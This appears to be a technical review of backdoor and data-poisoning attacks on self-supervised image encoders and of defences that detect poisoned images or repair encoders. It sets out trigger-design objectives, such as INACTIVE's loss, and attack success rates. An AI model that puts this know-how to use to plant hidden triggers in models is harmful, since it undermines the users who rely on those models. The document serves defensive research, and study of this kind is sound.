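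The tint is also a poor clue for matching views. The recipes listed for SimCLR, MoCo, SimSiam and BYOL shift each view's colours with a probability of 80% and turn the view grey with a probability of 20%. If these choices are independent, both views keep their original colours only about 2.6% of the time.

Unlike the frequency pattern, which blur can hide, a mild colour trigger may remain visible in both views, but it can still fail for the first reason.

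The appendix to *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* proves that such a trigger must fail with an ideal encoder. Suppose that $F$ gives identical features to all views of an image:

$$
F(A_1(x)) = F(A_2(x)) \quad \text{for all } A_1, A_2 \in \mathcal{S}_A
$$

where $\mathcal{S}_A$ is the set of alterations used in training. If the trigger $T$ is itself in that set, then $F(T(x)) = F(A(x))$ for every alteration $A$. A classifier that sees only these features must give the triggered ship the same label as any other view of the ship.

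No real encoder is this consistent, and few triggers exactly match an alteration in the set. The paper argues that real encoders also ignore small changes that resemble the training alterations. As evidence, it reports that an encoder trained with SimCLR barely distinguished images warped by WaNet from randomly altered ones, and that the two groups overlapped in a t-SNE plot.

*IPBA* (2025), which studies encoders that several parties train together, shows the same overlap for WaNet and for a photo filter. But in another of its plots, the WaNet images are far from the clean ones. If the warp had no effect on the encoder's output, clean, altered and warped copies of an image would all be in the same place. Overlap with altered images therefore doesn't by itself prove that the encoder has erased a trigger.

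### Separating the trigger from the alterations

The paper's own attack, INACTIVE, searches for a faint trigger that ordinary colour changes do not imitate. For each picture, it compares the triggered copy $x'$ with a randomly altered copy $\tilde{x}$ and rewards large differences in hue, saturation, value and lightness (value and lightness are two measures of brightness):

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{disentangle}} = -\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s}\;\sum_{c \in \{H,S,V,L\}} \lVert c(x') - c(\tilde{x})\rVert_2
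$$

$D_s$ is the attacker's own set of unlabelled images. A second term keeps the triggered image close to the original so that people don't notice the change. A third term pulls the triggered image's features towards those of target-class images.

INACTIVE's developers compared it with older triggers on six combinations of pretraining and classification datasets:

| Trigger | Average attack success rate | Lowest | Highest |
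|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet warp | 10.9% | 5.2% | 18.0% |
| Photo filter "Xpro2" | 21.5% | 5.9% | 42.4% |
| Photo filter "Kelvin" | 25.9% | 1.2% | 73.0% |
| Frequency pattern | 29.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Visible patch | 96.9% | 96.1% | 98.4% |
| INACTIVE | 99.1% | 98.0% | 99.8% |

The averages support the claim that faint triggers often fail, but the ranges are harder to explain by overlap alone. When the classification task was traffic signs, the Kelvin filter succeeded on 73.0% of images after pretraining on STL10 and on 2.5% after pretraining on CIFAR-10. The frequency pattern succeeded on 8.2% after pretraining on STL10 and on 98.0% after pretraining on CIFAR-10. The resemblance between a filter and a colour change does not vary that much between datasets.

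The evidence for the separation term is also mixed. For encoders pretrained on STL10, removing the term lowered the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.6% to 67.8%, so the attack still mostly worked without it. Removing the pull towards target-class features from the trigger's objective lowered the rate to 10.2%.

The published table also appears to show that the version without the separation term lacked a preliminary stage for preparing the trigger. If so, the fairer comparison is with a version that lacked only that stage. In that comparison, the separation term raised the success rate by 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 points on traffic signs, but lowered it by 49 points on house numbers.

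### Poisoning the data or training the encoder

INACTIVE's attacker retrains a finished clean encoder and passes it on to users, which goes well beyond adding images to a dataset. This approach comes from BadEncoder (2022), whose loss directly trains the encoder to give triggered pictures the features of target-class pictures. INACTIVE adjusts the trigger and the encoder together, and its attacker knows which alterations the original training used.

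Its 99.1% therefore shows that an encoder can contain an almost invisible backdoor while staying accurate on clean images. It doesn't show whether ordinary pretraining would learn that trigger from poisoned data, because the attacker built the backdoor into the training loss. BLTO is relevant to that question because the victim trains the encoder with an ordinary objective and the attacker supplies only images.

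Comparisons between attacks often blur the difference between poisoning the training data and altering the encoder. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* compares INACTIVE's success rates of nearly 100% on CIFAR-10 with BLTO's 85% to 95%, though it notes that the attackers have different capabilities. *FIDA* (2026) separates data poisoning from attacks that alter the encoder, but its data poisoning category includes an attack that matches INACTIVE's description.

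The same problem affects the finding about faint triggers, because the comparison changed the attack as well as the training. The INACTIVE paper used poisoned data with changed labels to attack networks trained with labels, but used BadEncoder to attack self-supervised encoders.

A trigger that works poorly when an attacker trains the encoder directly can work better through data poisoning alone. The frequency pattern averaged 29.3% with BadEncoder, but data poisoning alone often did much better on CIFAR-10. BadEncoder starts from an encoder that has already learned to ignore many small changes, and it penalises departures from that encoder's features on clean images. Poisoned data can influence an encoder before it has learned what to ignore.

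The low rates for photo filters and WaNet are therefore weak evidence about ordinary pretraining. Huang and colleagues' low rate for WaNet doesn't settle the question, because their poisoned images came from many classes. To test the overlap explanation directly, researchers could apply a photo filter or a warp to undistorted images of a single class, then pretrain with and without the matching alteration in the training recipe.

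## A separate cluster or a mixture with the target class

Some researchers find that an encoder that has learned the trigger mixes triggered images with clean images of the target class, while others find that it places them in a tight cluster far from the clean images. A mixture suggests that the encoder represents the trigger as another feature of the class, whereas a separate cluster suggests that it has learned a distinct trigger feature, which the classifier then maps to the class.

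### The same triggers with and without labels

In 2024, Li and colleagues published a direct comparison of training with and without labels. They trained ResNet-18 networks both ways, using SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo (the predecessor of MoCo v2) for the label-free encoders. They put the trigger on 1% of the images, all from the target class and all with correct labels. One trigger was the frequency pattern from CTRL, their earlier attack, and the other was a 5×5 patch. Training lasted 20 epochs with labels and 500 without, to give similar accuracy on clean images. The table gives attack success rates:

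| Dataset | With labels, patch | With labels, frequency | SimCLR, frequency | BYOL, frequency | MoCo, frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.5% | 66.7% | 98.3% | 61.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.7% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | 84.2% | 98.4% | 42.4% | 45.1% | 48.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the frequency-pattern trigger worked better with SimCLR than with supervised training. The MoCo result adds to an existing disagreement, since Dai and colleagues found no backdoor with MoCo v2 on the same dataset.

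The comparison has no result for a patch at a fixed position. Li and colleagues give the lower left corner as an example in one passage, but their list of settings and detailed descriptions put the patch at a random position. The patch results are also inconsistent. One table gives success rates of 33.2% for SimCLR and 53.1% for MoCo, the same figures the CTRL paper gave for SimCLR and SimSiam. Another table gives 57.0% and 45.6% for a patch of the same size.

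### How quickly the loss falls

With labels, the loss on images with the patch or the frequency pattern dropped almost to zero in the first few epochs, well before the loss on clean images did. Without labels, the losses on poisoned and clean images fell at about the same pace over all 500 epochs, though the loss on poisoned images was slightly lower on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. The curves were similar for the patch and for three other network designs.

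Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of training has to learn. On CIFAR-10, the target class was aeroplanes. A network trained with labels can learn from the poisoned images that the trigger means "aeroplane" and ignore the aeroplane itself. A label-free encoder has to learn both the trigger and the aeroplane, because the trigger connects the poisoned images only to one another, while the aeroplane connects them to the clean images of the class.

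But the supervised loss directly measures how well the network predicts the target label, while the contrastive loss measures how well the encoder matches two views of one image. In a rough calculation with SimCLR's settings in this experiment (batches of 512 and a temperature of 0.5), the contrastive loss is 4.94 if the two views match perfectly and the 1,022 negatives are all at right angles to them. If the batch contains five poisoned images and the encoder gives all of them identical features, the loss on each rises only to 4.99. Similar loss curves therefore don't rule out a very tight cluster.

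A test of Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence from 2021, gives more detail. It isolates the images whose loss falls lowest early in training. The table shows what share of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images it caught:

| Share of all images isolated | With labels, frequency | Without labels, frequency | With labels, patch | Without labels, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.8% | 2.4% | 93.6% | 0.8% |
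| 5% | 99.4% | 39.6% | 99.6% | 24.3% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 56.0% | 99.8% | 32.2% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 63.6% | 99.8% | 43.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the method fails without labels, and attribute the higher figures further down the loss ranking mainly to the low poisoning rate. But the poisoning rate doesn't explain those figures, because a random 5% of the images would contain about 5% of the poisoned ones whatever the rate. The 5% with the lowest losses contained 39.6% and 24.3% of the poisoned images. Many of these images therefore had unusually low losses, though not the very lowest, which suggests that the trigger made their views somewhat easier to match.

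### Evidence for a mixture

CTRL's developers had earlier used t-SNE to plot triggered test images. These images overlapped the target class after SimCLR training but formed a separate group after supervised training. However, the supervised attack put the trigger on images of every class, so the two plots differed in the attack as well as the training method. The 2024 comparison put the trigger on correctly labelled target-class images for both training methods and found the same difference.

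The entanglement ratio, the share of poisoned images among the neighbours of clean target-class images, supports the plots. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, poisoned images made up about 31% of those neighbours, and clean target-class images made up roughly the same share. In the networks trained with labels, poisoned images were about as rare among those neighbours as images of an unrelated class. The size of the CIFAR-100 sample is unclear, because Li and colleagues describe taking 800 images per class and the dataset has only 600 per class.

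They also cut a SimCLR encoder short at different depths and trained a classifier on what remained:

| Last part of the encoder kept | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, first block | 64.5% | 15.2% |
| Layer 3, second block | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| Layer 4, first block | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Layer 4, second block | 83.1% | 86.4% |

The network apparently links the trigger to the class in the same late layers that separate the classes. Earlier layers may already detect the trigger without linking it to aeroplanes.

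Li and colleagues found similar evidence when they pruned the neurons that were least active on clean images. In the network trained with labels, removing about 240 neurons ended the attack and reduced accuracy only slightly. In the label-free encoders, accuracy and attack success fell together, as they would if the trigger and the target class shared many neurons. Saha and colleagues' patch seems to have behaved differently, since their student encoder learned the classes from clean images without inheriting the backdoor.

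### What happens when the trigger is too strong

How much triggered images mix with the target class depends on the trigger's strength. As in the CTRL paper, the attack's success rate in training without labels rose and then fell as the frequency pattern became stronger. Li and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the features of a clean image and those of its triggered copy, which indicates how much of the original content the copy's features retain. In training with labels, the mutual information quickly fell to its minimum without weakening the attack. It declined gradually in training without labels, where the attack worked best when the features still retained some of the original content.

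They found the same rise and fall with patches of different widths on CIFAR-10:

| Width of the patch | Share of the picture | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.1% | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 pixels | 2.4% | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 pixels | 9.8% | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 pixels | 22% | 0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 pixels | 39% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The rates of about 10% for a single pixel suggest that the count includes images from the target class itself. If so, a rate of zero means that the classifier failed to recognise even aeroplanes once they carried the patch. The encoder did respond to the large patches, which moved images away from the target class even though only aeroplanes had carried them in training.

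A large patch also hides part of the image, and there are no figures for a clean encoder. Hiding the image can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 10-pixel patch almost never worked with SimCLR but succeeded about 65% of the time with BYOL and MoCo.

### Detectors that look for a separate cluster

Two older detectors rely on poisoned images forming a recognisable group within the target class. Both need labels, so the researchers supplied them for the test.

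Activation clustering splits the features of each class into two groups and calculates a silhouette score, which is high when the groups are compact and well separated. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, the target class of a SimCLR encoder, aeroplanes, scored lower than some clean classes, including dogs, so the detector missed the attack. But only about a tenth of the aeroplane images were poisoned, and the best split may have reflected some other difference between the images.

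SCAn uses a small clean dataset to learn how images vary within a class, then looks for a class that fits a mixture of two groups better than one. The CTRL paper tested it on 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean images. With a 1% poisoning rate there were only 500 poisoned training images, so most of the triggered images must have been new to the encoder. The table gives the share of triggered images that SCAn found:

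| Clean images wrongly flagged | Without labels, frequency | With labels, frequency | With labels, patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 28.0% | 63.0% | 97.0% |
| 1% | 28.0% | 66.5% | 97.0% |
| 2% | 28.0% | 68.0% | 97.0% |

The two frequency columns are the fairest comparison because they use the same trigger with different training. Accepting more false alarms did not raise the 28%, which is consistent with most of the triggered images falling inside the clean group.

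The patch results are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues later reported the same frequency results but gave 51.5% for the supervised patch at the strictest setting, whereas the CTRL paper reported 97.0%. When they tested a patch without labels, SCAn found 28.4% of the triggered images at the strictest setting and 76.7% at the loosest, which is higher than the 68.0% for the frequency pattern with labels. A cluster's visibility therefore depends on the trigger as well as the labels.

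They also examined one step of DBD, Huang and colleagues' defence, without running the rest of it. This step separates trustworthy from suspicious images. A classifier trained on the label-free features was about as confident on poisoned images as on clean target-class images, and its confidence varied less on the poisoned ones. A filter that discards low-confidence images would therefore keep the poisoned images.

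### Attacks that produce a distant cluster

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, found almost the opposite arrangement. They measured four existing attacks:

- **BadEncoder** retrains a clean encoder to give triggered images the features of a few target-class pictures.
- **An attack by Carlini and colleagues** pairs triggered images with a false caption.
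- **WB and AdvEmbed** were designed for supervised classifiers, and Tao and colleagues adapted them.

As with INACTIVE, the attacker controls how a clean encoder is retrained, so these measurements don't show what ordinary label-free training does with poisoned images.

Their main measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is small when one set of points needs little movement to match another. For clean features $P$ and triggered features $Q$, it is

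$$
W(P,Q) = \left(\inf_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\gamma}\,\lVert u-v\rVert^2\right)^{1/2}
$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing the points of the two sets. To make this practical with hundreds of dimensions, they project the points onto random lines and combine the distances along those lines.

With BadEncoder, the distance between clean and triggered images was 0.1073, about 14 times the distance between two random sets of clean images (0.0075). The average cosine similarity was 0.99 between triggered images and 0.27 between clean ones.

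Tao and colleagues also built an attack of their own, DRUPE, which spreads triggered images out and moves them closer to the clean ones. In the next table, they divide the distance by the spread of the clean features. The figures are averages over nine pairs of datasets, except for AdvEmbed, which has one:

| Attack | Attack success rate | Similarity between clean images | Similarity between triggered images | Distance between clean and triggered images |
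|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.0% | 0.33 | 0.96 | 12.27 |
| WB | 95.4% | 0.30 | 0.96 | 2.17 |
| AdvEmbed | 94.9% | 0.31 | 0.98 | 2.67 |
| DRUPE | 97.7% | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.77 |

DRUPE's success shows that a backdoor doesn't need a tight or distant cluster. Triggered images cluster in BadEncoder largely because its loss pulls them all towards the same few reference pictures.

The distance between triggered and clean images also doesn't establish that the triggered images form a cluster separate from the target class. For the plots that introduce the problem, Tao and colleagues compare triggered images with clean pretraining images of every kind, not with clean images of the target class. A set of ordinary aeroplane images would also be more alike than a random set of images, and would lie some distance from it. The similarity of 0.99 is still convincing evidence that the triggered images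 form a tight cluster.

They left out Saha and colleagues' patch attack and CTRL, saying that both need the same dataset for pretraining and classification and that they succeed only 1.0% and 20.4% of the time, respectively. But both attacks have had effects across datasets. In the CTRL paper's main results, 20.4% is CTRL's lowest success rate, and 1.0% matches the rate for PoisonedEncoder, not the patch attack, so they may have read the wrong row.

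Captions, which act much like labels, can also cause poisoned images to form a distant cluster, even when the attacker does not control training. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes poisoned images in CLIP as tightly clustered and far from clean data.

### How both descriptions can hold

A tight cluster can lie in the middle of the target class, beside it or somewhere else. In the following invented example, pairs of clean aeroplane images have an average similarity of 0.5, so each image has a similarity of about 0.71 to the centre of its class. The triggered images are nearly identical to one another, and the classifier assigns each image to the class with the most similar centre.

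| Triggered images' similarity to the aeroplane centre | Their similarity to the closest other centre | A clean aeroplane's similarity to a triggered image | Closest to a clean aeroplane | Classifier's answer for triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.64 | Triggered images | Aeroplane |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | Other aeroplanes | Aeroplane |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | Other aeroplanes | The other class |

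The cluster is equally tight in every row. In the first row, a clean aeroplane is closer to the triggered images than to most other aeroplanes, so the entanglement ratio is high. In the second row, the cluster is separate from the clean aeroplanes but still on the aeroplane side of the decision boundary, so the attack works without mixing. The third row fits the patches that were too large.

The example also shows a weakness in the CTRL paper's ratio, which counted only clean images as possible neighbours of a triggered image. In the second row, those neighbours would all be aeroplanes, so the ratio would be 100% even though the triggered images formed a separate cluster. The later version of the ratio also counts triggered images, so it is better evidence of mixing.

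Li and colleagues found signs of such a cluster. In a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, triggered images were much closer to one another than clean images of any class were to each other. On a scale where the smallest average distance within a group is 0, triggered images scored 0 and every clean class scored at least 0.56. OPTICS, a method for finding dense clusters, picked out 99.6% of the poisoned training images and no clean ones.

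This is the best evidence that a cluster can form without any label signal, since neither the training nor the cluster search used labels or captions. "Mixture" is also too strong a word for this encoder, because the poisoned images were close to the clean aeroplanes but hardly any clean aeroplanes lay inside the dense cluster. Activation clustering could miss this arrangement because it looks for two well-separated groups, not a small dense one within a class.

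Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a more distant cluster in *DIFT*. They selected the training images in the densest regions of a SimCLR encoder's feature space and measured how far each was from ten clean images of every class. The poisoned images were clearly further from their closest class than the clean images were. The plot's scale runs to 10, but two vectors of length one can be at most 2 apart, so the features were evidently not scaled to length one. The poisoned images may therefore have been further away because their feature vectors were longer, without pointing in a very different direction.

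Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that poisoned images should cluster, but it explains little about these triggers. It assumes that adding the trigger $A$ brings any two images $z$ and $z'$ closer together:

$$
C\,\lVert A(z)-A(z')\rVert \le \lVert z-z'\rVert, \qquad C \ge 1
$$

Adding the same ripple to two images leaves the difference between them unchanged, so $C$ must be 1, and the part of the bound that depends on the poisoning rate disappears. A second result assumes that the trigger already brings the images' features together, which is the effect that needs explaining.

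The OPTICS result concerns poisoned training images, which were all aeroplanes. For an attack to work, the encoder must also place triggered images of other things near them. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. They trained classifiers on a different dataset from the encoder's, a test they had also run for the CTRL paper. This time they report that the classifier assigned most triggered images to a single wrong class, although the images showed many different things and the classifier's training data was clean.

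## Finding poisoned images with the encoder they poisoned

A defender who has only unlabelled images and the encoder trained on them can use the encoder to search for the trigger, without knowing the trigger or the target class in advance. If the search succeeds, the encoder responds to the trigger differently than to the rest of the image, which is evidence that it has learned the trigger as a feature.

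### Pasting suspect patches on other images

In 2023, Tejankar and colleagues built a search of this kind, called PatchSearch, against the patch attack of Saha and colleagues. It needs no labels and no trusted images:

1. Train an encoder on the poisoned dataset and sort the training images into 1,000 clusters by their features.
2. For a given image, find the 60×60-pixel window that did most to place it in its cluster. Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions behind a classifier's decision, can do this if the cluster centres take the place of classes.
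3. Paste the window on 1,000 other images that lie close to the centres of their own clusters, and so are hard to move. The number that move to the first image's cluster is its poison score.
4. Score two random images from each cluster, drop the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeat until none remain. This covers about 8,000 of the 127,000 images.
5. Paste the 20 highest-scoring windows on training images and train a separate small classifier to recognise the result. Remove every training image that it flags, then pretrain a new encoder on the rest.

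The third step comes close to a direct test for a trigger feature, because it measures whether a patch moves images to the same place whatever else they show. The table gives averages over ten pairs of target class and trigger on ImageNet-100:

| Encoder used for the search | Poisoning rate | Poisoned images among the top 20 | Share of all poisoned images removed | Share of removed images that were poisoned |
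|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL, ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 58.8% |
| MoCo-v3, vision transformer | 0.5% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 48.3% |
| MoCo-v3, vision transformer | 1% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 59.5% |
| MoCo v2, ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 52.5% | – | – |

With MoCo-v3 at the 1% rate, retraining on the filtered data raised accuracy on triggered images from 38.2% to 63.7%, compared with 64.6% for a clean encoder, and lowered the attack success rate from 51.2% to 1.5%. The paper's detailed results give 37.7% instead of 38.2%, and 64.7% instead of 64.6%.

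The top-20 column provides most of the evidence about the encoder. The classifier in the last step learns the patch from pixels, so it could find the remaining poisoned images even if the encoder barely responded to them. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 20 randomly chosen images would usually include no poisoned ones.

Tejankar and colleagues count MoCo v2 as a failure. The attack on it succeeded only 14.2% of the time, which they considered too weak to detect, so they cleaned its training data using the vision transformer's search instead. But 52.5% is about 100 times the share of poisoned images in the dataset. The figure is an average, so the search may have worked for some triggers and failed for others, but at least some of these encoders held usable information about the patch.

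A defender can also use the encoder to estimate the trigger's size. When Tejankar and colleagues varied the width of the search window from 10 to 200 pixels, the search worked best near 50, the trigger's real width. The poison scores also varied most relative to their average at the best width, so a defender can use that variation to choose the width.

A high poison score doesn't prove that anyone has attacked the data, because ordinary details can move images too. On a clean dataset, PatchSearch removed about 6,000 images, far more than the 1,567 it removed from the poisoned dataset with the same kind of encoder. The search always returns its 20 highest-scoring windows, even if the data contains no trigger. In that case, the windows presumably show a mixture of ordinary details, and a classifier trained on them flags many harmless images.

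### Covering regions of the image

*Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023) keeps most of PatchSearch but finds the suspect window differently. Its method, PoisonCAM, makes 256 copies of an image, blacks out a different square in each and checks which cluster each copy falls into.

Let $m_j$ be 1 at the pixels that square $j$ covers and 0 elsewhere. The score $a_j$ is 1 if covering the square moves the image out of the cluster that most copies share. Otherwise, it is the copy's distance from the cluster's centre, scaled to between 0 and 1. Each pixel then gets the average score of the squares that covered it:

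$$
A = \frac{\sum_j m_j\, a_j}{\sum_j m_j}
$$

The window with the highest total becomes the suspect patch, and the pasting test follows as before.

Qian and colleagues reason that covering the trigger moves an image from the target class back to its true class. This can't explain their results on the training data, where every poisoned image truly belongs to the target class. More likely, the encoder separates the poisoned images in that class from the ordinary ones. With 1,000 clusters for 100 classes, a cluster averages about 127 images, so 650 poisoned Rottweilers could fill five clusters of their own. Covering the trigger would then move a poisoned image to a cluster of ordinary Rottweilers.

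For the attack on Rottweilers, 96% of PoisonCAM's top 100 patches contained the trigger, compared with 3% for PatchSearch. The gain looks different beside PatchSearch's original results. All the figures below are for MoCo-v3 with a vision transformer at a poisoning rate of 0.5%:

| Method | Share of poisoned images removed | Share of removed images that were poisoned | Images removed | Attack success rate after retraining |
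|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch, as Tejankar and colleagues reported it | 98.8% | 48.3% | 1,567 | 0.8% |
| PatchSearch, rerun by Qian and colleagues | 84.4% | 5.4% | 12,808 | 4.8% |
| PoisonCAM | 98.7% | 49.3% | 1,571 | 0.7% |

PoisonCAM did much better than the rerun of PatchSearch but about the same as PatchSearch's original results. Qian and colleagues used the official PatchSearch code and don't explain why their rerun did worse than the original. The results support the idea that a poisoned encoder can be used to find the trigger patch, but they are weak evidence that covering regions works better than Grad-CAM.

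The rerun also shows that PatchSearch can fail to isolate a trigger the encoder has learned. With laptops as the target, the attack succeeded 52.4% of the time before any defence and 24.5% after PatchSearch. PoisonCAM started from the same poisoned encoder and reduced the rate to 2.4%.

### When the trigger becomes detectable

A search can also fail because it comes too early. Tejankar and colleagues tested BYOL encoders at intervals during training, with the patch on half the images of the target class:

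| Epoch | Accuracy on clean images | False positives, Rottweiler | False positives, ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27% | 73 | 68 |
| 40 | 43–44% | 392 | 66 |
| 60 | 53% | 3,145 | 285 |
| 100 | 61% | 2,690 | 1,042 |
| 200 | 66–67% | 1,927 | 896 |

The false positives are out of 4,950. At epoch 20, adding the patch lowered accuracy by only about 2 points, so the encoder hardly responded to it. The backdoor formed later, while the encoder was also learning to separate the classes. Qian and colleagues saw the same pattern with MoCo-v3, where false positives for laptops rose from 114 at epoch 20 to 2,390 at epoch 60. False positives for geese took longer to rise, reaching 1,223 only at epoch 100.

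### Triggers that have no location

PatchSearch and PoisonCAM both look for a trigger that fits inside a window. Tejankar and colleagues acknowledge that PatchSearch assumes a patch smaller than the objects in the picture. The ripple from *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* does not fit in any window, so blacking out one square leaves most of it in place, and pasting a window into another image carries over only a fragment.

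Neither group tested the ripple. *DEFUSE* states that a defence built for visible coloured patches fails on other triggers. If such a defence failed on the ripple, that would not be evidence that the encoder had ignored it.

DIFT, the 2026 defence by Zhu and colleagues, can find this trigger because it looks only at where images lie in feature space. After each epoch, it estimates how crowded the space is around every training image:

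$$
\rho_i = \frac{1}{d_k(x_i)}
$$

Here $x_i$ is the image's feature vector and $d_k(x_i)$ is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The method flags the images with the highest density as possibly poisoned.

Some clean images also lie in crowded regions, so DIFT keeps only the suspects that are far from a small set of trusted images, ten from each class. It repeats this selection after later epochs, keeping only the images selected every time, until the set stops changing. It then uses label spreading, which extends a label from a few known points to similar ones, to find poisoned images it missed.

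Zhu and colleagues compared DIFT with an older density filter from Li and colleagues, which removes dense clusters and retrains the encoder. The table gives success rates for the frequency pattern at a poisoning rate of 1%:

| Dataset | Training method | No defence | Older density filter | DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 99.0% | 47.4% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo | 97.8% | 51.9% | 2.5% |
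| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 98.4% | 52.4% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 96.2% | 74.7% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | MoCo | 95.9% | 65.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 96.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 49.1% | 37.1% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo | 67.1% | 48.8% | 5.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 53.8% | 41.6% | 3.6% |

They also tested the patch attack and CorruptEncoder, and report that DIFT's protection extends to them. The ImageNet-100 pictures were again only 64×64 pixels.

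A trigger with no location in the image can therefore still have a recognisable location in feature space. But not all the poisoned images lie in the dense core. Before label spreading, DIFT found only a small share of them, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that it missed those near the edges of the cluster. DIFT also needs the trusted images to distinguish a dense cluster of poisoned images from a dense cluster of ordinary ones.

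Finding the images does not undo what the encoder has learned from them. Before continuing with the filtered data, DIFT briefly trains the encoder to push the $n$ suspects apart, using the loss

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}} = -\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\sqrt{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}
\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2
$$

The first term pushes the suspected images' features apart. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, stops the vectors from growing without limit, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the calculation stable. When Zhu and colleagues left this step out for SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time. The encoder still responded to the ripple even though later training included few poisoned images, which is good evidence of a lasting trigger feature. It's less clear that the crowding itself causes the backdoor, because other ways of disturbing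 these images' features might have removed it too.

### Two opposite uses of density

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* also measures distances to neighbours, but it treats poisoned images as outliers in sparse regions, while DIFT looks for unusually dense regions. Both can be right, because the result depends on $k$, the number of neighbours considered. If 500 poisoned images form a tight cluster far from everything else, the 50th neighbour of each is another poisoned image close by, but the 600th must be a clean image, which may be far away.

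*DEFUSE* says that the density signal used for CLIP does not work for encoders trained on images alone. This need not conflict with DIFT's results, since an encoder can give poisoned images close neighbours without placing them far from the clean data as a group. In the SimCLR encoder that Li and colleagues examined, the dense cluster lay near clean images of the target class.

### Recovering a trigger from a finished encoder

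If an encoder has a distinct trigger feature, a defender might be able to work backwards from the encoder to a pattern that activates it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, in *SSLDefender*, search for a pattern $\Delta$ that gives different clean images similar features. For a batch of $B$ images, the main part of their objective is to maximise

$$
\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{p=1}^{B}\sum_{q=1}^{B}\cos\big(f(x_p\oplus\Delta),\, f(x_q\oplus\Delta)\big)
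$$

where $x_p$ and $x_q$ are images and $f$ is the encoder. They then fine-tune the encoder so that images with and without the pattern have similar features, while a second network helps to preserve accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, this cut the attack success rate from 30.9% to 2.1% for the patch with BYOL, and from 89.8% to 0.6% for a frequency trigger.

Fine-tuning could produce these reductions even if the search hadn't found the trigger, so Zhang and colleagues also tried three random patterns in place of the recovered one. The backdoor came from BadEncoder, the attack that retrains a clean encoder, and succeeded 99.0% of the time without a defence. Fine-tuning with the recovered pattern lowered the success rate to 1.9%, while the random patterns lowered it to 41.4%, 51.3% and 77.4%.

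Random patterns removed part of the backdoor, but the recovered pattern was far more effective, so the search must have extracted something specific from the encoder. However, BadEncoder is a favourable case because its triggered images have nearly identical features, which is what the search looks for. The random-pattern comparison covers only this attack, so it is unclear how much the recovered pattern contributed for the patch and the frequency trigger.

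The recovered pattern also doesn't have to resemble the attacker's. Zhang and colleagues aim only for a similar effect, and a clean encoder may have patterns of its own that make different images look alike. DECREE, an earlier detector, therefore treats an encoder as backdoored only if the pattern it recovers is small enough. Zhang and colleagues report that DECREE's pattern reduced BadEncoder's success rate from 96.8% to 35.2%, while theirs reduced it to 1.9%. But their main results show that the 96.8% was measured on a SimCLR encoder and the 1.9% on a BYOL encoder, so the comparison mixes results from different encoders.

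### Checking against other encoders

Two defences from 2026 do not search for a pattern. *DEFUSE* trains an image generator to turn the suspect encoder's features back into a picture, then uses a separate encoder to compare that picture with the original. Pictures generated from triggered images tend to show the target class or nothing meaningful. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to detect whether the suspect encoder's features for an image agree with those of several trusted encoders.

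This approach suits triggers that cover the whole image because it assumes nothing about a trigger's shape. The theoretical guarantee in *The Platonic Defense* covers only features paired with a randomly chosen wrong image, not features altered by a trigger, which the method aims to detect. Both methods detect a mismatch between an image and its features. That mismatch could come from a learned trigger feature or from a pattern that even a clean encoder would represent as similar to the target class, as may be the case with BLTO's trigger.
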